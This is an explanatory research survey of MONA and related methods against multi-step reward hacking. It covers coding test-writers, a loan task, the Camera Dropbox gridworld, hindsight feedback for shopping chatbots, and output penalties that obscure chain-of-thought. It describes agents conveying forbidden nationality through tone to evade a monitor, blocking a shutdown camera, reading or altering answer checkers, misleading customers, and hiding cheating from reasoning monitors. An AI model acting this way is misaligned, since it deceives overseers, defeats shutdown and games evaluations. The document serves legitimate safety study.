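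Code-A1 lets the coder's results affect the test writer's reward, but reverses the incentive. The coder earns more when its code passes, and the test writer earns more when the code fails. Before the system has recorded any past failures on a problem, the test writer's reward is

$$R_T = \alpha \times \text{share of valid tests} + (1 - \alpha) \times (1 - \text{pass rate})$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.5. If we use the scores from the invented example as the share of valid tests, the thorough tests earn 0.475 + 0.2 = 0.675 and the trivial ones 0.425 + 0 = 0.425. The later result now counts in favour of thorough tests.

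*Code-A1* uses separate models to write the code and the tests, arguing that a single model that can see its own code while writing tests may collude with itself. It would lose reward for writing weak tests but regain it when its code passed them. As a precaution, the single-model version in the paper's comparisons could not see the code when writing tests, so those comparisons do not show how often such collusion would occur.

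Separating the models lets the test writer study the code and look for its weaknesses. In one case, code for finding sets of three numbers that add up to zero passed the human-written tests but mishandled repeated numbers. During training, the test writer learned to try lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the mistake. However, coding ability improved only slightly over training on human-written tests. The average score on three benchmarks rose from 56.23 to 56.95 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 70.37 to 70.72 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one.

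A test writer with this reward could also make the code fail by giving wrong expected answers. Code-A1 prevents this by running each test input through a reference solution and replacing any wrong answer. Without a reference solution, the reward could encourage wrong answers. In the MONA experiment, a valid input with a wrong answer still earned 0.3 points. If such tests made all the code fail, the formula would give them 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65, almost as much as the thorough tests. Once the coder passed 80 per cent of the thorough tests, the reward for those tests would fall to 0.575, less than the reward for the wrong ones.

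Other adversarial methods also rely on ground truth. *ATGen* (2025) trains a test writer on increasingly subtle bugs, using programs that pass its current tests but fail the ground-truth tests. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) first trains the model to write tests that agree with a reference solution, then to write tests that expose wrong programs.

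### Training without ground truth

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu et al., 2026) is closer to the situation the MONA experiment represents, because it can work without any reference code or tests. One model writes eight solutions and eight tests for each problem, and a selection rule uses the pattern of passes and failures to pick out a group of solutions that are probably correct. The coder earns a reward of 1 for each solution in this group. A test earns 1 if a randomly chosen member of the group passes it.

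A test that can never fail would satisfy that rule every time. ZeroCoder therefore adds a second reward. A program makes small faulty changes to the chosen solution, and the reward increases with the number of altered versions the test catches. The weight of this reward rises from 1 at the start of training to 1.5 at the end, so the model learns to write valid tests first and demanding ones later.

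The researchers measured the effect of the second reward in a version that also used ten problems with known answers to adjust the selection rule. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 34.7 per cent on coding benchmarks. Training raised this to 42.2 per cent with the second reward but only 35.3 per cent without it, probably because the coder learned little from trivial tests.

The table compares how the four methods reward a correct but trivial test that all the code passes.

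| Method | Reward for the trivial test | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0 | Ground-truth tests |
| CoVer | 0 | Ground-truth tests |
| Code-A1 | 0.5 out of 1, with no past failures on record | Reference solution |
| ZeroCoder | 1 out of a possible 2 to 2.5 | None, or ten problems with known answers |

GRPO compares each test with others for the same problem, so a trivial test can still rank below others under the last two methods, but only if the model also writes some better ones.

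ZeroCoder's rewards can also go wrong when the tests are demanding. Suppose most of the solutions sort a list in descending order when the problem asks for ascending order. A test that expects descending order agrees with these solutions and catches faulty changes to their code, so the test and the solutions can both earn full reward. When Fan, Liu and colleagues checked the selected solutions against official tests, the share of wrong ones sometimes rose during training. Using the ten known problems to adjust the selection rule kept that share lower.

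A horizon of one would not remove this problem. Each role already learns only from its own reward, but that reward depends on the other role's output, so the two can adapt to each other over many updates. *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains one agent to write tests and another to repair software, calls this "degenerate coordination" and avoids it by training them separately. The test writer earns reward for tests that distinguish the original faulty program from a known correct version, and an official evaluator, not the test writer, decides whether a repair succeeded.

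## Loan decisions made from a summary the agent wrote

In the second language-model experiment in the MONA proposal, the agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a loan application and writes a summary of it as the intermediate output. It then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the task to represent agents that seem to follow an approved procedure while secretly passing along information that the procedure forbids.

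### Labels that reward discrimination

The applications are synthetic. Each is for a $5,000 loan and lists the applicant's age, gender, income, expenses, occupation, education and nationality. Expenses are close to income, so some applicants have a little money left over each year and others spend more than they earn.

The researchers labelled every applicant with money left over "accept" and everyone else "reject". They then reversed 30 per cent of the labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and everyone labelled "reject" English. The correct label therefore agrees with cash flow in 70 per cent of cases and with nationality in all of them.

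A decision that matches the label earns 1 and any other decision earns −1. If a share $p$ of the decisions match, the average reward is

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

Because the researchers reversed labels at random, nationality is the only clue to which ones they reversed. An agent that follows nationality can average 1, while one that ignores it can do no better than follow cash flow, which gives $p = 0.7$ and an average of 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues prefer the agent with the lower average because its decisions are fairer.

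The monitor is a frozen copy of the same model. It rates each summary from 0 (no reference to nationality) to 10 (nationality is part of the guidance), and indirect hints also raise the rating. The agent's penalty is a tenth of the rating. The table shows the credit for three kinds of summary with $\gamma = 1$, assuming the agent then makes the best use of the summary.

| Summary | Monitor's reward | Decision reward | Credit under ordinary RL | Credit under MONA |
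|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| States the nationality | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Conveys it without alerting the monitor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under ordinary RL, the penalty makes an open statement earn less reward than a neutral summary, but a concealed hint still earns the most. Under MONA, the neutral summary and the concealed hint earn the same reward.

### Changing only the nationality

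Farquhar and colleagues trained five agents with each method, using different random seeds. The ordinary RL agents earned close to the maximum reward for their decisions, while the MONA agents earned roughly 0.4. The average penalty from the monitor was below 0.002 for both. A developer with only these figures would have concluded that ordinary RL produced a better loan officer with similarly low penalties.

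To find out what the decisions depended on, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the label. An agent that follows cash flow still averages a reward of 0.4 on the altered applications, while one that follows nationality alone gets every decision wrong and averages −1. The ordinary RL agents' reward fell sharply, but the MONA agents' hardly changed.

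The agent trained with ordinary RL conveyed the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English, without giving nationality as a reason. The MONA agent's summaries were more neutral.

The overseer's reward helped MONA less here than in the coding experiment, where the scorer probably preferred thorough tests. The monitor gave neutral and slanted summaries the same score, so the first step's reward did not discourage slanting. The agent probably stayed neutral because a summary that consistently changes its tone with the applicant's nationality is no easier to write than a plain one, whereas trivial tests are easier to write than thorough ones. Training still pushed the MONA agent's second step to match the biased labels, so it would probably have learned to use a clear clue in the summaries if there had been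 one.

### Giving the summary to a frozen model

The ordinary RL agent's success does not by itself prove that the two steps had learned to work together. A slanted summary might sway any reader, in which case the agent could make the second decision just as it would have done before training. Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave the agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared its decisions with the agent's own:

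$$\text{learned decision advantage} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}$$

For example, if the agent averages a reward of 0.8 and the frozen model averages 0.6 from the same summaries, the advantage is 25 per cent. A higher figure means more of the reward depends on the agent making the decision itself.

Under ordinary RL, the advantage started low and rose gradually. Early in training, the agent exploited the way an untrained model already reacted to a summary. Later it found a better strategy, in which it learned to get more out of the summaries in its second step than the frozen model could. The frozen model's decisions became worse as a result. This later strategy is multi-step reward hacking because it needs both a slanted summary and a decision-maker that has learned to interpret it.

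The MONA agent had an advantage of about 50 per cent, similar to the ordinary RL agent's at the end of training. It wrote neutral summaries and learned to make better decisions from them. A high advantage therefore indicates a coordinated hack only if the decisions also change with nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues call the early strategy a single-step hack because nearly all of the hack happens in the summary. MONA gives the agent no reason to learn this strategy either, because the slanted summary earns no reward in its own step. Its benefit comes with the loan decision, which is beyond the one-step horizon. The only single-step hacks that MONA leaves in place are those that earn their reward immediately.

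### A penalty with the wrong sign

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more for discussing nationality in the summary. With the figures in the table, stating the nationality openly would earn 2 (1 from the monitor and 1 from the decision), while conveying it unnoticed would still earn only 1. Yet the ordinary RL agent kept leaving nationality out of its summaries and conveying it through their tone.

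The penalty therefore cannot have taught the agent to conceal its reasons. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before RL began. RL can strengthen only behaviour that the agent sometimes tries, so an agent that never states the nationality cannot learn that doing so would earn a bonus. Its summaries did vary in tone, however, and the decision was more likely to earn a reward when the tone happened to match the label. The initial reluctance may come from earlier safety training, which discourages chat models from showing open bias.

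An experiment without a monitor fits this explanation. *Do models say what they learn?* (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on similar applications, with labels that depended only on whether the applicant was Canadian or American. Afterwards, the model followed nationality in about 99.5 per cent of 2,000 new cases but never gave it as a reason. The model wrote its reasoning and decision in one response, so a horizon of one step would not have prevented this.

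A developer who removed the monitor to avoid teaching concealment might therefore still get concealment, because the reward for biased decisions would remain. The accident does not prove that such penalties are harmless. If a model began by stating the nationality openly, the penalty would discourage that, and ordinary RL would still reward the model for using the information less visibly.

### When approval comes from a frozen model's results

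The monitor checks for one fault and gives the agent no guidance on whether a summary is useful. A designer could measure usefulness by having a frozen model finish the task from the agent's summary and using that model's reward as the approval for the summary. The agent's own later decision then does not affect the credit for the summary, so the agent cannot gain by coordinating with its future self. The automatic step labels for mathematical solutions work in a similar way.

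Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task while still training on single steps. The agent quickly learned to slant its summaries again, and changing the nationality in the application once more changed the frozen model's decisions.

Suppose the frozen model matches the label 70 per cent of the time after a neutral summary and 90 per cent after a slanted one. The approval is then 0.4 for the neutral summary and 0.8 for the slanted one. The horizon is still one, but the summary's reward now includes the result of the later step. This only requires the frozen model's decisions to depend on tone, as they did early in the training of the ordinary RL agent, even if the model has not learned any scheme.

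The MONA proposal's result about expert approval makes this failure less surprising, because that result measures success by the task's own reward. In the loan task, nobody can average more than 0.4 on that reward without using nationality, so approval that accurately predicts the reward favours summaries that convey nationality.

### Six ways to construct approval

A frozen model's result is one possible source of approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe six, in roughly decreasing order of safety. When approval depends more on the outcome the agent achieves, the measured reward tends to be higher, but the agent also has more room for strategies that the overseer does not understand.

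| How the overseer sets the approval | What this permits |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after the action | Plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | Plans the overseer can follow but perhaps not carry out |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Plans the predictor understands, including hacks it does not report |
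| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and scores the result | Hacks the overseer can complete without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and scores the result | Hacks that work in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and calculates its return | Everything that ordinary RL permits |

Approving only what the overseer could finish themselves is safe but wastes much of a capable agent's ability. Farquhar and colleagues expect that approving actions by their predicted usefulness will often be the right choice, because judging a plan is often easier than devising it. They class the rewards in their main coding and loan experiments as this kind of approval.

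A stronger predictor can make the overseer more likely to approve a hack. If the overseer of the loan task consulted a prediction market, a trader might notice the hidden nationality and bet that the summary would lead to a high reward. The market price would rise, and the overseer would approve the summary without learning why the price rose. Lindner told Filan that a market might still work if none of its participants thought of the hack, but might fail once some did.

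In the failed repair, the frozen model finishes the task, much as an overseer might. This can block a hack that depends on a code only the agent knows, because another reader would be very unlikely to complete the hack, but it does not block a hack that nudges the reader towards the rewarded decision.

If the agent itself finishes the task in a perfect simulator, it has much the same incentives as in ordinary RL. An imperfect simulator removes only the incentive for hacks that depend on something the simulator leaves out, such as a fault in a real payment system. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a designer could just as well run ordinary RL inside the simulator.

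Lindner nevertheless saw one advantage in simulating an outcome before it happens. In Filan's example of a chemical that makes people generous, an overseer who watches a simulation of themselves taking it and then giving a high rating can become suspicious before the chemical affects their judgement, which is no longer possible when they rate the real outcome. Filan answered that the same suspicion could lead an overseer to reject an unusual business plan that would work.

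The order of the six rests mostly on an argument about incentives, not on measurements. Farquhar and colleagues left testing them in a realistic setting to later work, and Heath has begun that work in the gridworld, using approval models learned from data.

### Showing overseers what happened next

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as MONA, recommends giving overseers the information that MONA withholds. It studied chatbots that advise people on what to buy. The chatbot has a full list of each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. If the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, the chatbot can earn a high rating by raising false hopes. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on offer had it, but a chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two did.

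Liang and colleagues delayed the rating. In their method, hindsight feedback, the overseer rates the conversation only after learning the result of the customer's decision. A language model simulates the decision and its result, for example that the customer bought a television without 8K resolution. In the main experiments, language models also played the customers and the overseers.

The researchers scored the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that did not meet the stated requirement. For a suitable product, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO. Satisfaction is on a scale from −1 to 1.

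| Feedback during training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Rating after an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Rating after an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Even the less accurate simulation in the last row made the advice useful on average. Liang and colleagues explain that the chatbot can gain by making an overseer's expectations too optimistic, but its words cannot change the simulated outcome of a given purchase if the simulator runs without access to the conversation. The simulator may still be wrong, but the chatbot cannot bias the errors in its own favour.

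The researchers also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and one trained with hindsight, on 200 people. Just after the conversation, people rated the first chatbot 3.74 out of 5 and the second 3.69. Once buyers knew whether the product met their requirement, the average ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 per cent for the first chatbot and 23 per cent for the second. The effect on a general test of flattery was much smaller. The share of answers that shifted with the user's stated preferences was 68.5 per cent before training, 70.0 after training on immediate feedback and 66.7 after training with hindsight.

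Liang and colleagues also prove that looking further ahead makes the feedback more accurate. If the overseer sees $N$ steps of consequences, the estimated difference in usefulness between two chatbots is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for $N = 0$ and about 0.05 for $N = 50$.

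The proof assumes that overseers judge consequences correctly once they see them. That is reasonable for a television, since anyone can check whether it has 8K resolution. In the loan task, however, the outcome score itself is wrong. An overseer who learns that a decision matched the biased label has more reason to approve the slanted summary that led to it, so seeing further ahead would not correct the problem.

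MONA relies on an overseer's foresight, so its training doesn't use evidence of whether the advice worked. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings was much like a MONA agent with a poorly informed overseer. It was trained on ratings of one conversation at a time, without the later result, and it learned to mislead people within that conversation. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a better-informed overseer to guard against such single-step hacks. In the shopping task, this could be someone with the list of product features, who would spot the lie before anyone bought anything. That remedy isn't available when nobody can know the relevant facts until later.

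Hindsight lacks MONA's protection against multi-step hacks. If the agent can arrange a future that looks good for reasons the overseer misses, the overseer will reward the first move towards it. The shopping chatbot had little chance to do this, because the customer made the purchase and the result was easy to check. Liang and colleagues expect longer tasks with several stages to need more adaptive simulations. An agent that keeps acting through those stages would also have more chances to shape the outcomes the overseer sees. Farquhar and colleagues therefore think foresight, combined with separate measures against flattery, will be safer for agents far more capable than people.

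## A gridworld agent that blocks the camera

The coding and loan tasks had two steps each, so the optimisation horizon could only be one or two. Farquhar and colleagues' third experiment, a small grid game called Camera Dropbox, allowed horizons from 1 to 50. The intermediate output is a box the agent leaves in front of a camera.

### One box or two

The game goes back to Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015). A robot can move around a grid and push blocks. Its designers want it to push exactly one block into a hole. A camera points along the bottom row of the grid, and a simple program switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block in the hole. But the robot's reward is slightly higher with more blocks in the hole. It can get this extra reward by pushing one block in front of the camera, pushing the others into the hole, and then pushing in the one that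 was blocking the view. Armstrong noted that the robot could learn this by trial and error, without knowing anything about the camera.

In Armstrong's version, each block in the hole has a 0.99 chance of producing the reward of 1. A second block raises the chance to 0.9999, and using all six blocks instead of one adds less than 0.01. The hack therefore increases the agent's expected total reward only if the penalty per step is very small. At 0.01 per step, even one extra step would outweigh the gain.

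Farquhar and colleagues made the hack much more rewarding. Their grid is four by four squares, with the hole in the bottom left corner and the camera beyond the bottom right corner. It has two boxes, neither of which starts at the edge. Each box pushed into the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The episode ends after 50 steps, or earlier if the camera sees a box go in. If one box is on the bottom row between the camera and the hole, it blocks the camera's view, so the agent can push in the other box and then the first.

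The designers' intended reward, which the agent never receives, is 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. Suppose the honest route takes 6 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 17.

| | Measured return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| One box in 6 steps | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Two boxes in 17 steps | 1.83 | −0.17 |

The second box is worth as much as 100 steps cost, so blocking the camera pays whenever the agent can finish in time.

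Readers of Armstrong's post asked why the designers wouldn't penalise extra blocks, and one suggested ending the episode whenever the camera's view is blocked. Either fix would work, but only because the hack is easy to see in this game. The experiments keep the faulty reward because they are meant to represent tasks where the designers don't know what to fix.

### Value iteration as a dial

The game is small enough for a computer to store a number for every possible arrangement of the agent and the boxes. Value iteration calculates these numbers without any trial and error. They all start at 0, and each update replaces them using the rule

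$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s,a) + V(s')\,]$$

The new number for a situation is the best available sum of the next reward and the old number for the situation that follows.

After the first update, only situations where the next push sends a box into the hole have a positive number, 0.99. After the second update, situations one move further away have 0.98. Each update accounts for one more move, so after $M$ updates each number is the most the agent can earn in $M$ steps. If the agent takes the action that gave the maximum in the last update, it has an optimisation horizon of $M$. This is myopic optimisation when $M = 1$ and ordinary RL when $M = 50$.

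This calculation finds the best plan within each horizon, so the results do not depend on which actions an agent tried or how well a neural network learned from them.

Armstrong had already used the number of updates this way in a simplified version of his own game, which he describes in *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*.

| Updates | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moves at random |
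| 3 | Crashes itself quickly, which saves the cost of further steps |
| 6 | Pushes one box into the hole, and the camera has it switched off |
| 17 | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes |
| 20 | Blocks the camera and pushes in all the boxes by the most efficient route |

The reward and the camera are the same in every row. With 6 updates, the robot does what its designers want only because the hack takes more steps than its horizon covers. A designer who tested the robot at that setting would have found nothing wrong with the reward.

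### Adding an expert's approval

Armstrong's robot had no approval reward, so it did nothing useful until the horizon was long enough to include the reward for a box. Farquhar and colleagues supplied approval from a simulated expert. They found the expert's policy, which pushes in exactly one box, by using value iteration on the intended reward. The approval for an action was the return the expert could expect from the resulting situation.

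Lindner explained to Filan that this approval does not encourage the hack because the expert would still push in only one box after the agent blocks the camera, so blocking it does not raise the expert's expected return. Approval based on an expert's expected return is therefore safe only if the expert would not finish the hack, unlike the honest expert in the flood-defence example.

With exact approval, the agent did the intended task even with a horizon of one. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where the hack took relatively few steps. With a long enough horizon, it did so from every starting position. When Farquhar and colleagues set the approval to zero everywhere, the agent, like Armstrong's robot, needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

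The longest safe horizon depends on how complicated the hack is. In one variant with four semi-translucent boxes, the agent had to line up one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A larger grid lengthened both the honest route and the hack, so both required a longer horizon. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise estimating this number conservatively.

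### When the approval is noisy

An expert who can already do the task perfectly is a limited test, since the agent could just imitate it. The researchers therefore added random errors to the approval, with a standard deviation of up to 0.9, almost the value of a box. Moving one step closer to finishing normally changes the expert's expected return by only about 0.01, so even errors of 0.3 can hide which way the agent should go.

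With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, because a longer horizon can include the reward for pushing in a box, which has no noise. Lindner recalled that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still produced the intended behaviour. The noise raised the shortest workable horizon but had little effect on the longest, because the hack still took as many steps as before. He told Filan that the noise did much less harm than he had expected.

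However, very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval at all. A likely reason is that some of the random errors favoured situations where a box blocked the camera. Although approval helps the agent do the task, inaccurate approval can also encourage the hack.

Filan pointed out that people's mistakes are seldom random. Lindner agreed that random noise is a fairly benign error. He expected dangerous hacks to be hard to find by chance, so even approval based on a random policy would probably be safe. A consistent bias towards the first steps of a hack would be more serious, and it is an open question whether overseers have such a bias. Lindner did not expect it to be common, and thought a longer horizon could make up for other consistent mistakes. He also hoped people would correct a bias once somebody pointed it out.

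### The objective for a horizon of several steps

For horizons between one step and the whole episode, Farquhar and colleagues give a general objective. In situation $s_t$, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t}^{t+M} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) \;+\; r^A(s_{t+M+1}, a_{t+M+1})\right]$$

The sum contains the task's own rewards for the current step and the next $M$ steps. ($M$ excludes the current step, unlike the number of updates in value iteration.) The approval counts once, for the first step after the sum ends, and represents everything that happens later.

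If the agent instead collected approval at every step, it could gain by never finishing. The expert's expected return near the hole is almost 1, so the agent would collect almost 5 in approval by moving back and forth there for five steps, whereas pushing the box in would earn 1 and end the episode. The bicycle's bonus for riding towards the goal has the same problem.

### When a longer horizon earns less

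An agent with a longer horizon does not always earn more. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a small example in which the agent chooses between two paths at the start and then has no further choices. The table shows the reward at each of the three steps and the total that counts under each horizon, with $\gamma = 1$.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
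| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

With a horizon of one, the agent takes the upper path, because 1 is more than −1, and ends up with 91. With a horizon of two, it takes the lower path, because 9 is more than −9, and ends up with −91. With a horizon of three, it takes the upper path again. Optimising over the full episode can never earn less than optimising over a shorter horizon, but an intermediate horizon can do worse than a very short one. The one-step agent does well here only because the better path also has the better first reward.

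An agent can start a hack by the same kind of luck. Suppose the reward of 100 at the end of the upper path comes from a hack. An agent with a horizon of one takes that path because the first step gives slightly more reward, even though the 100 has no influence on its training.

In a longer task, an agent may complete the first steps of a hack by accident, and the remaining steps may then fit within its horizon. In Camera Dropbox, for example, the agent might push a box down to the bottom row on the way to the hole. That box now blocks the camera, and the agent needs fewer steps to get both boxes into the hole than it did at the start. A horizon of 10 steps therefore does not rule out a hack that takes a total of 17.

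This is consistent with MONA's theorem about incentives, which establishes only that the agent has no incentive to prepare the hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider accidental preparation much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks. They argue that long hacks that look good but are bad are hard to find in the real world, so an agent is unlikely to come across one without planning.

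Lindner's team tried to turn this argument into a guarantee. They considered assuming that a policy acting at random would almost never run into the hack, but Lindner told Filan that they had found no set of assumptions they were happy with. Filan suggested assuming that each reward equals the previous one plus a random change. Near-term rewards would then be a good guide to later ones, and reversals like the one in the table would be rare. Lindner preferred this to his team's own ideas, though neither he nor Filan had worked out the details.

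### Unlearning the hack

Value iteration finds any profitable plan within its horizon, but an agent that learns by trial and error may not learn a multi-step hack even when it has an incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in a fourth experiment, which they left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was willing to pay more than the other in exactly half of them. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and some used their opening bids to signal how much they were willing to pay, bidding 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. These attempts raised their rewards, but the agents always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the complicated training set-up.

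In Camera Dropbox, the hack also appeared when the researchers trained neural networks with PPO. On average over ten runs per method, agents trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera, while agents trained using MONA with exact approval learned to push in one box.

MONA might avoid the hack because the approval guides the agent towards the honest route so early that it seldom tries blocking the camera, or because training does not reinforce blocking when the agent tries it. To test the second explanation, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a network that already blocked the camera every time. During training, the agent stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained network needed. The researchers show the best of three runs and report that the others behaved similarly.

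With one box already in the hole and the other right beside it, the last step of the hack, pushing the second box in, still earned an immediate reward of 1, even with a horizon of one. MONA therefore had to change the agent's earlier steps. Under the exact approval, pushing a box in front of the camera scores lower than a move along the honest route because it wastes steps and brings the expert no closer to finishing.

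### Approval learned from data

The researchers derived the exact approval from a policy they had calculated from the intended reward. Designers who could write down the intended reward would not need MONA, so a practical version needs another source of approval. Heath's March 2026 follow-up instead used models trained on recorded episodes.

| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
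| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from the PPO results that the original team had released, so they confirm the published contrast but do not replicate it. He did rerun the value iteration.

For the third row, he trained two simple classifiers on situations and actions sampled from recorded episodes. One estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of the hack. An action's approval was the first estimate minus the second.

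Heath trained his agents for only 768 to 3,072 steps. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, or about 31 episodes if each ran to the 50-step limit. The original PPO runs lasted a million steps, or at least 20,000 episodes. The best agent's average return was −0.363, not much better than the −0.5 that an agent gets for wandering until time runs out.

An agent that seldom gets one box into the hole has little chance to discover a plan that involves two, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the learned approval is safe. The 11.9 per cent is equally weak evidence that such approval makes agents incompetent, since longer training might have raised it. Heath acknowledges both problems and adds that he ran most configurations only once. Ordinary RL with the same small budget of 1,536 steps would be a useful comparison. If it also showed no hacking, there would be no reason to credit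 the learned approval with preventing it.

This kind of approval has another problem that longer training would not fix. To train the second classifier, somebody has to label the episodes that contain a hack. This is easy when the hack leaves two boxes in a hole, but MONA is meant for hacks that nobody recognises. If the labeller mistook a successful hack for good work, the first classifier would learn to approve of blocking the camera, and even an agent with a horizon of one would learn to block it.

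## Final-answer rewards that reshape the reasoning before the answer

In the coding and loan tasks, the agent's intermediate output received its own score. A language model's chain of thought is also an intermediate output, but it usually gets no separate score unless the developer uses a process reward model. The reward depends on the answer, but training also assigns credit to the reasoning. Under GRPO, for example, every reasoning token gets the same advantage as the answer tokens.

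Developers read a model's reasoning to find out what the model is doing, which gives them a reason to leave it unscored. OpenAI showed in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning that reveals bad behaviour can make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the behaviour. It proposed penalising only the output. Drori, Marks and colleagues found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* (2025) that penalties on the output can have the same effect on the reasoning, which they call feedback spillover.

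### A penalised phrase that also left the reasoning

The same team had first reported the effect in July 2025. Marks, Drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on text puzzles with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. In one puzzle, the model read which objects had set off a detector and had to decide whether a new object would. A right answer earned 1. Using the word "detector" $n$ times in the answer and its short explanation cost

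$$\min(a n,\ b)$$

where $a$ is the price of each use and $b$ the largest possible penalty. The penalty did not apply to the reasoning, but the word became rarer there too. In one run, which the researchers chose as a clear example, it disappeared.

The second task gave the model access to a computer terminal. It had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones and submit the number to a checking program. The researchers had added a random number to the stored answer, so the correct size would fail the check. The model could pass only by reading the stored answer from the program's code or changing the program.

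When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost vanished from the reasoning as well. The model succeeded as often as before and still got the answer from a variable called GROUND_TRUTH.

To check that this did not depend on a single phrase, the researchers replaced the word-based penalty with a judge, GPT-4.1 mini. The judge read the model's explanations of its commands, but not the commands or the reasoning, and penalised mentions of reading the checking program. The researchers also applied the judge to the reasoning, without using the result in training, and found that it mentioned this less too. The pass rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty.

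Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, commented that Marks and colleagues' result had many caveats. The cheat was easy and probably needed little or no reasoning. The model trained on one task, so it could learn tricks specific to it. The researchers had designed the penalty to cause the effect, and it was about as close to scoring the reasoning as a penalty can be without looking at the reasoning. They had also set up the task so that only cheating earned a reward.

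Shah did not find the size of the effect alarming either. The judge's penalty on the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to about 0.13, while the pass rate fell by 11 points. This could mean that such penalties make a model less competitive, or that they do reduce the bad behaviour.

Luke Marks accepted the caveats but reported a longer run with the judge, which lasted 40,000 episodes instead of 10,000. The penalty on the reasoning fell to 0.05, and the pass rate was 87 per cent, above the 82.6 per cent average of the shorter runs. The loss in performance may shrink with more training, though one run is not enough to establish that. Shah had also asked how hard it was to get the result, and Marks answered that both word penalties were the first they tried, while the judge needed several versions of its instructions before it worked reasonably well.

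Another researcher, Tomek Korbak, pointed out that a model can satisfy a penalty on one word by making that word less likely everywhere. That would not work for a more complicated property. He also expected the effect to be weaker in larger models and in models with more training in reasoning.

### Three settings with larger models and new tasks

In their November experiments, Drori and colleagues answered Shah's objection about the single task by using three settings. They averaged ten runs for each result. In every setting, the reward was the task reward minus a penalty for some property of the output. They then checked the reasoning for the same property, but never used this check in training.

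The first setting was another terminal task, this time with Qwen3-8B. The model could reliably succeed only by reading a randomised answer from the program that checked its answers. In some runs, the researchers penalised the word "verifier", their name for this program. In others, they penalised anything a judge identified as talk of reading the program's code. Under either penalty, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned the source of the answer less often.

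In the second, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial of degree 4 to 8. The penalty applied if the output contained the derivative in expanded form. A model can avoid expanding it by using the product rule. The prompt included worked examples of this method, but Qwen-14B did not use it before training. After training with the penalty, the model no longer wrote the expanded derivative in its reasoning.

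The third setting used Qwen3-4B and questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor had named the correct answer. The researchers chose the "correct" answers at random, so the model needed the hint to do well. A judge penalised any mention of the hint in the output. The model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less in its reasoning.

A reader objected that in the polynomial task, the penalised behaviour was writing out the derivative, and the model had stopped doing it, so there was nothing left for a monitor to miss. The researchers agreed that this case shows a large change in the reasoning but no obfuscation. In the other two settings, however, the model was still doing what its reasoning had stopped mentioning.

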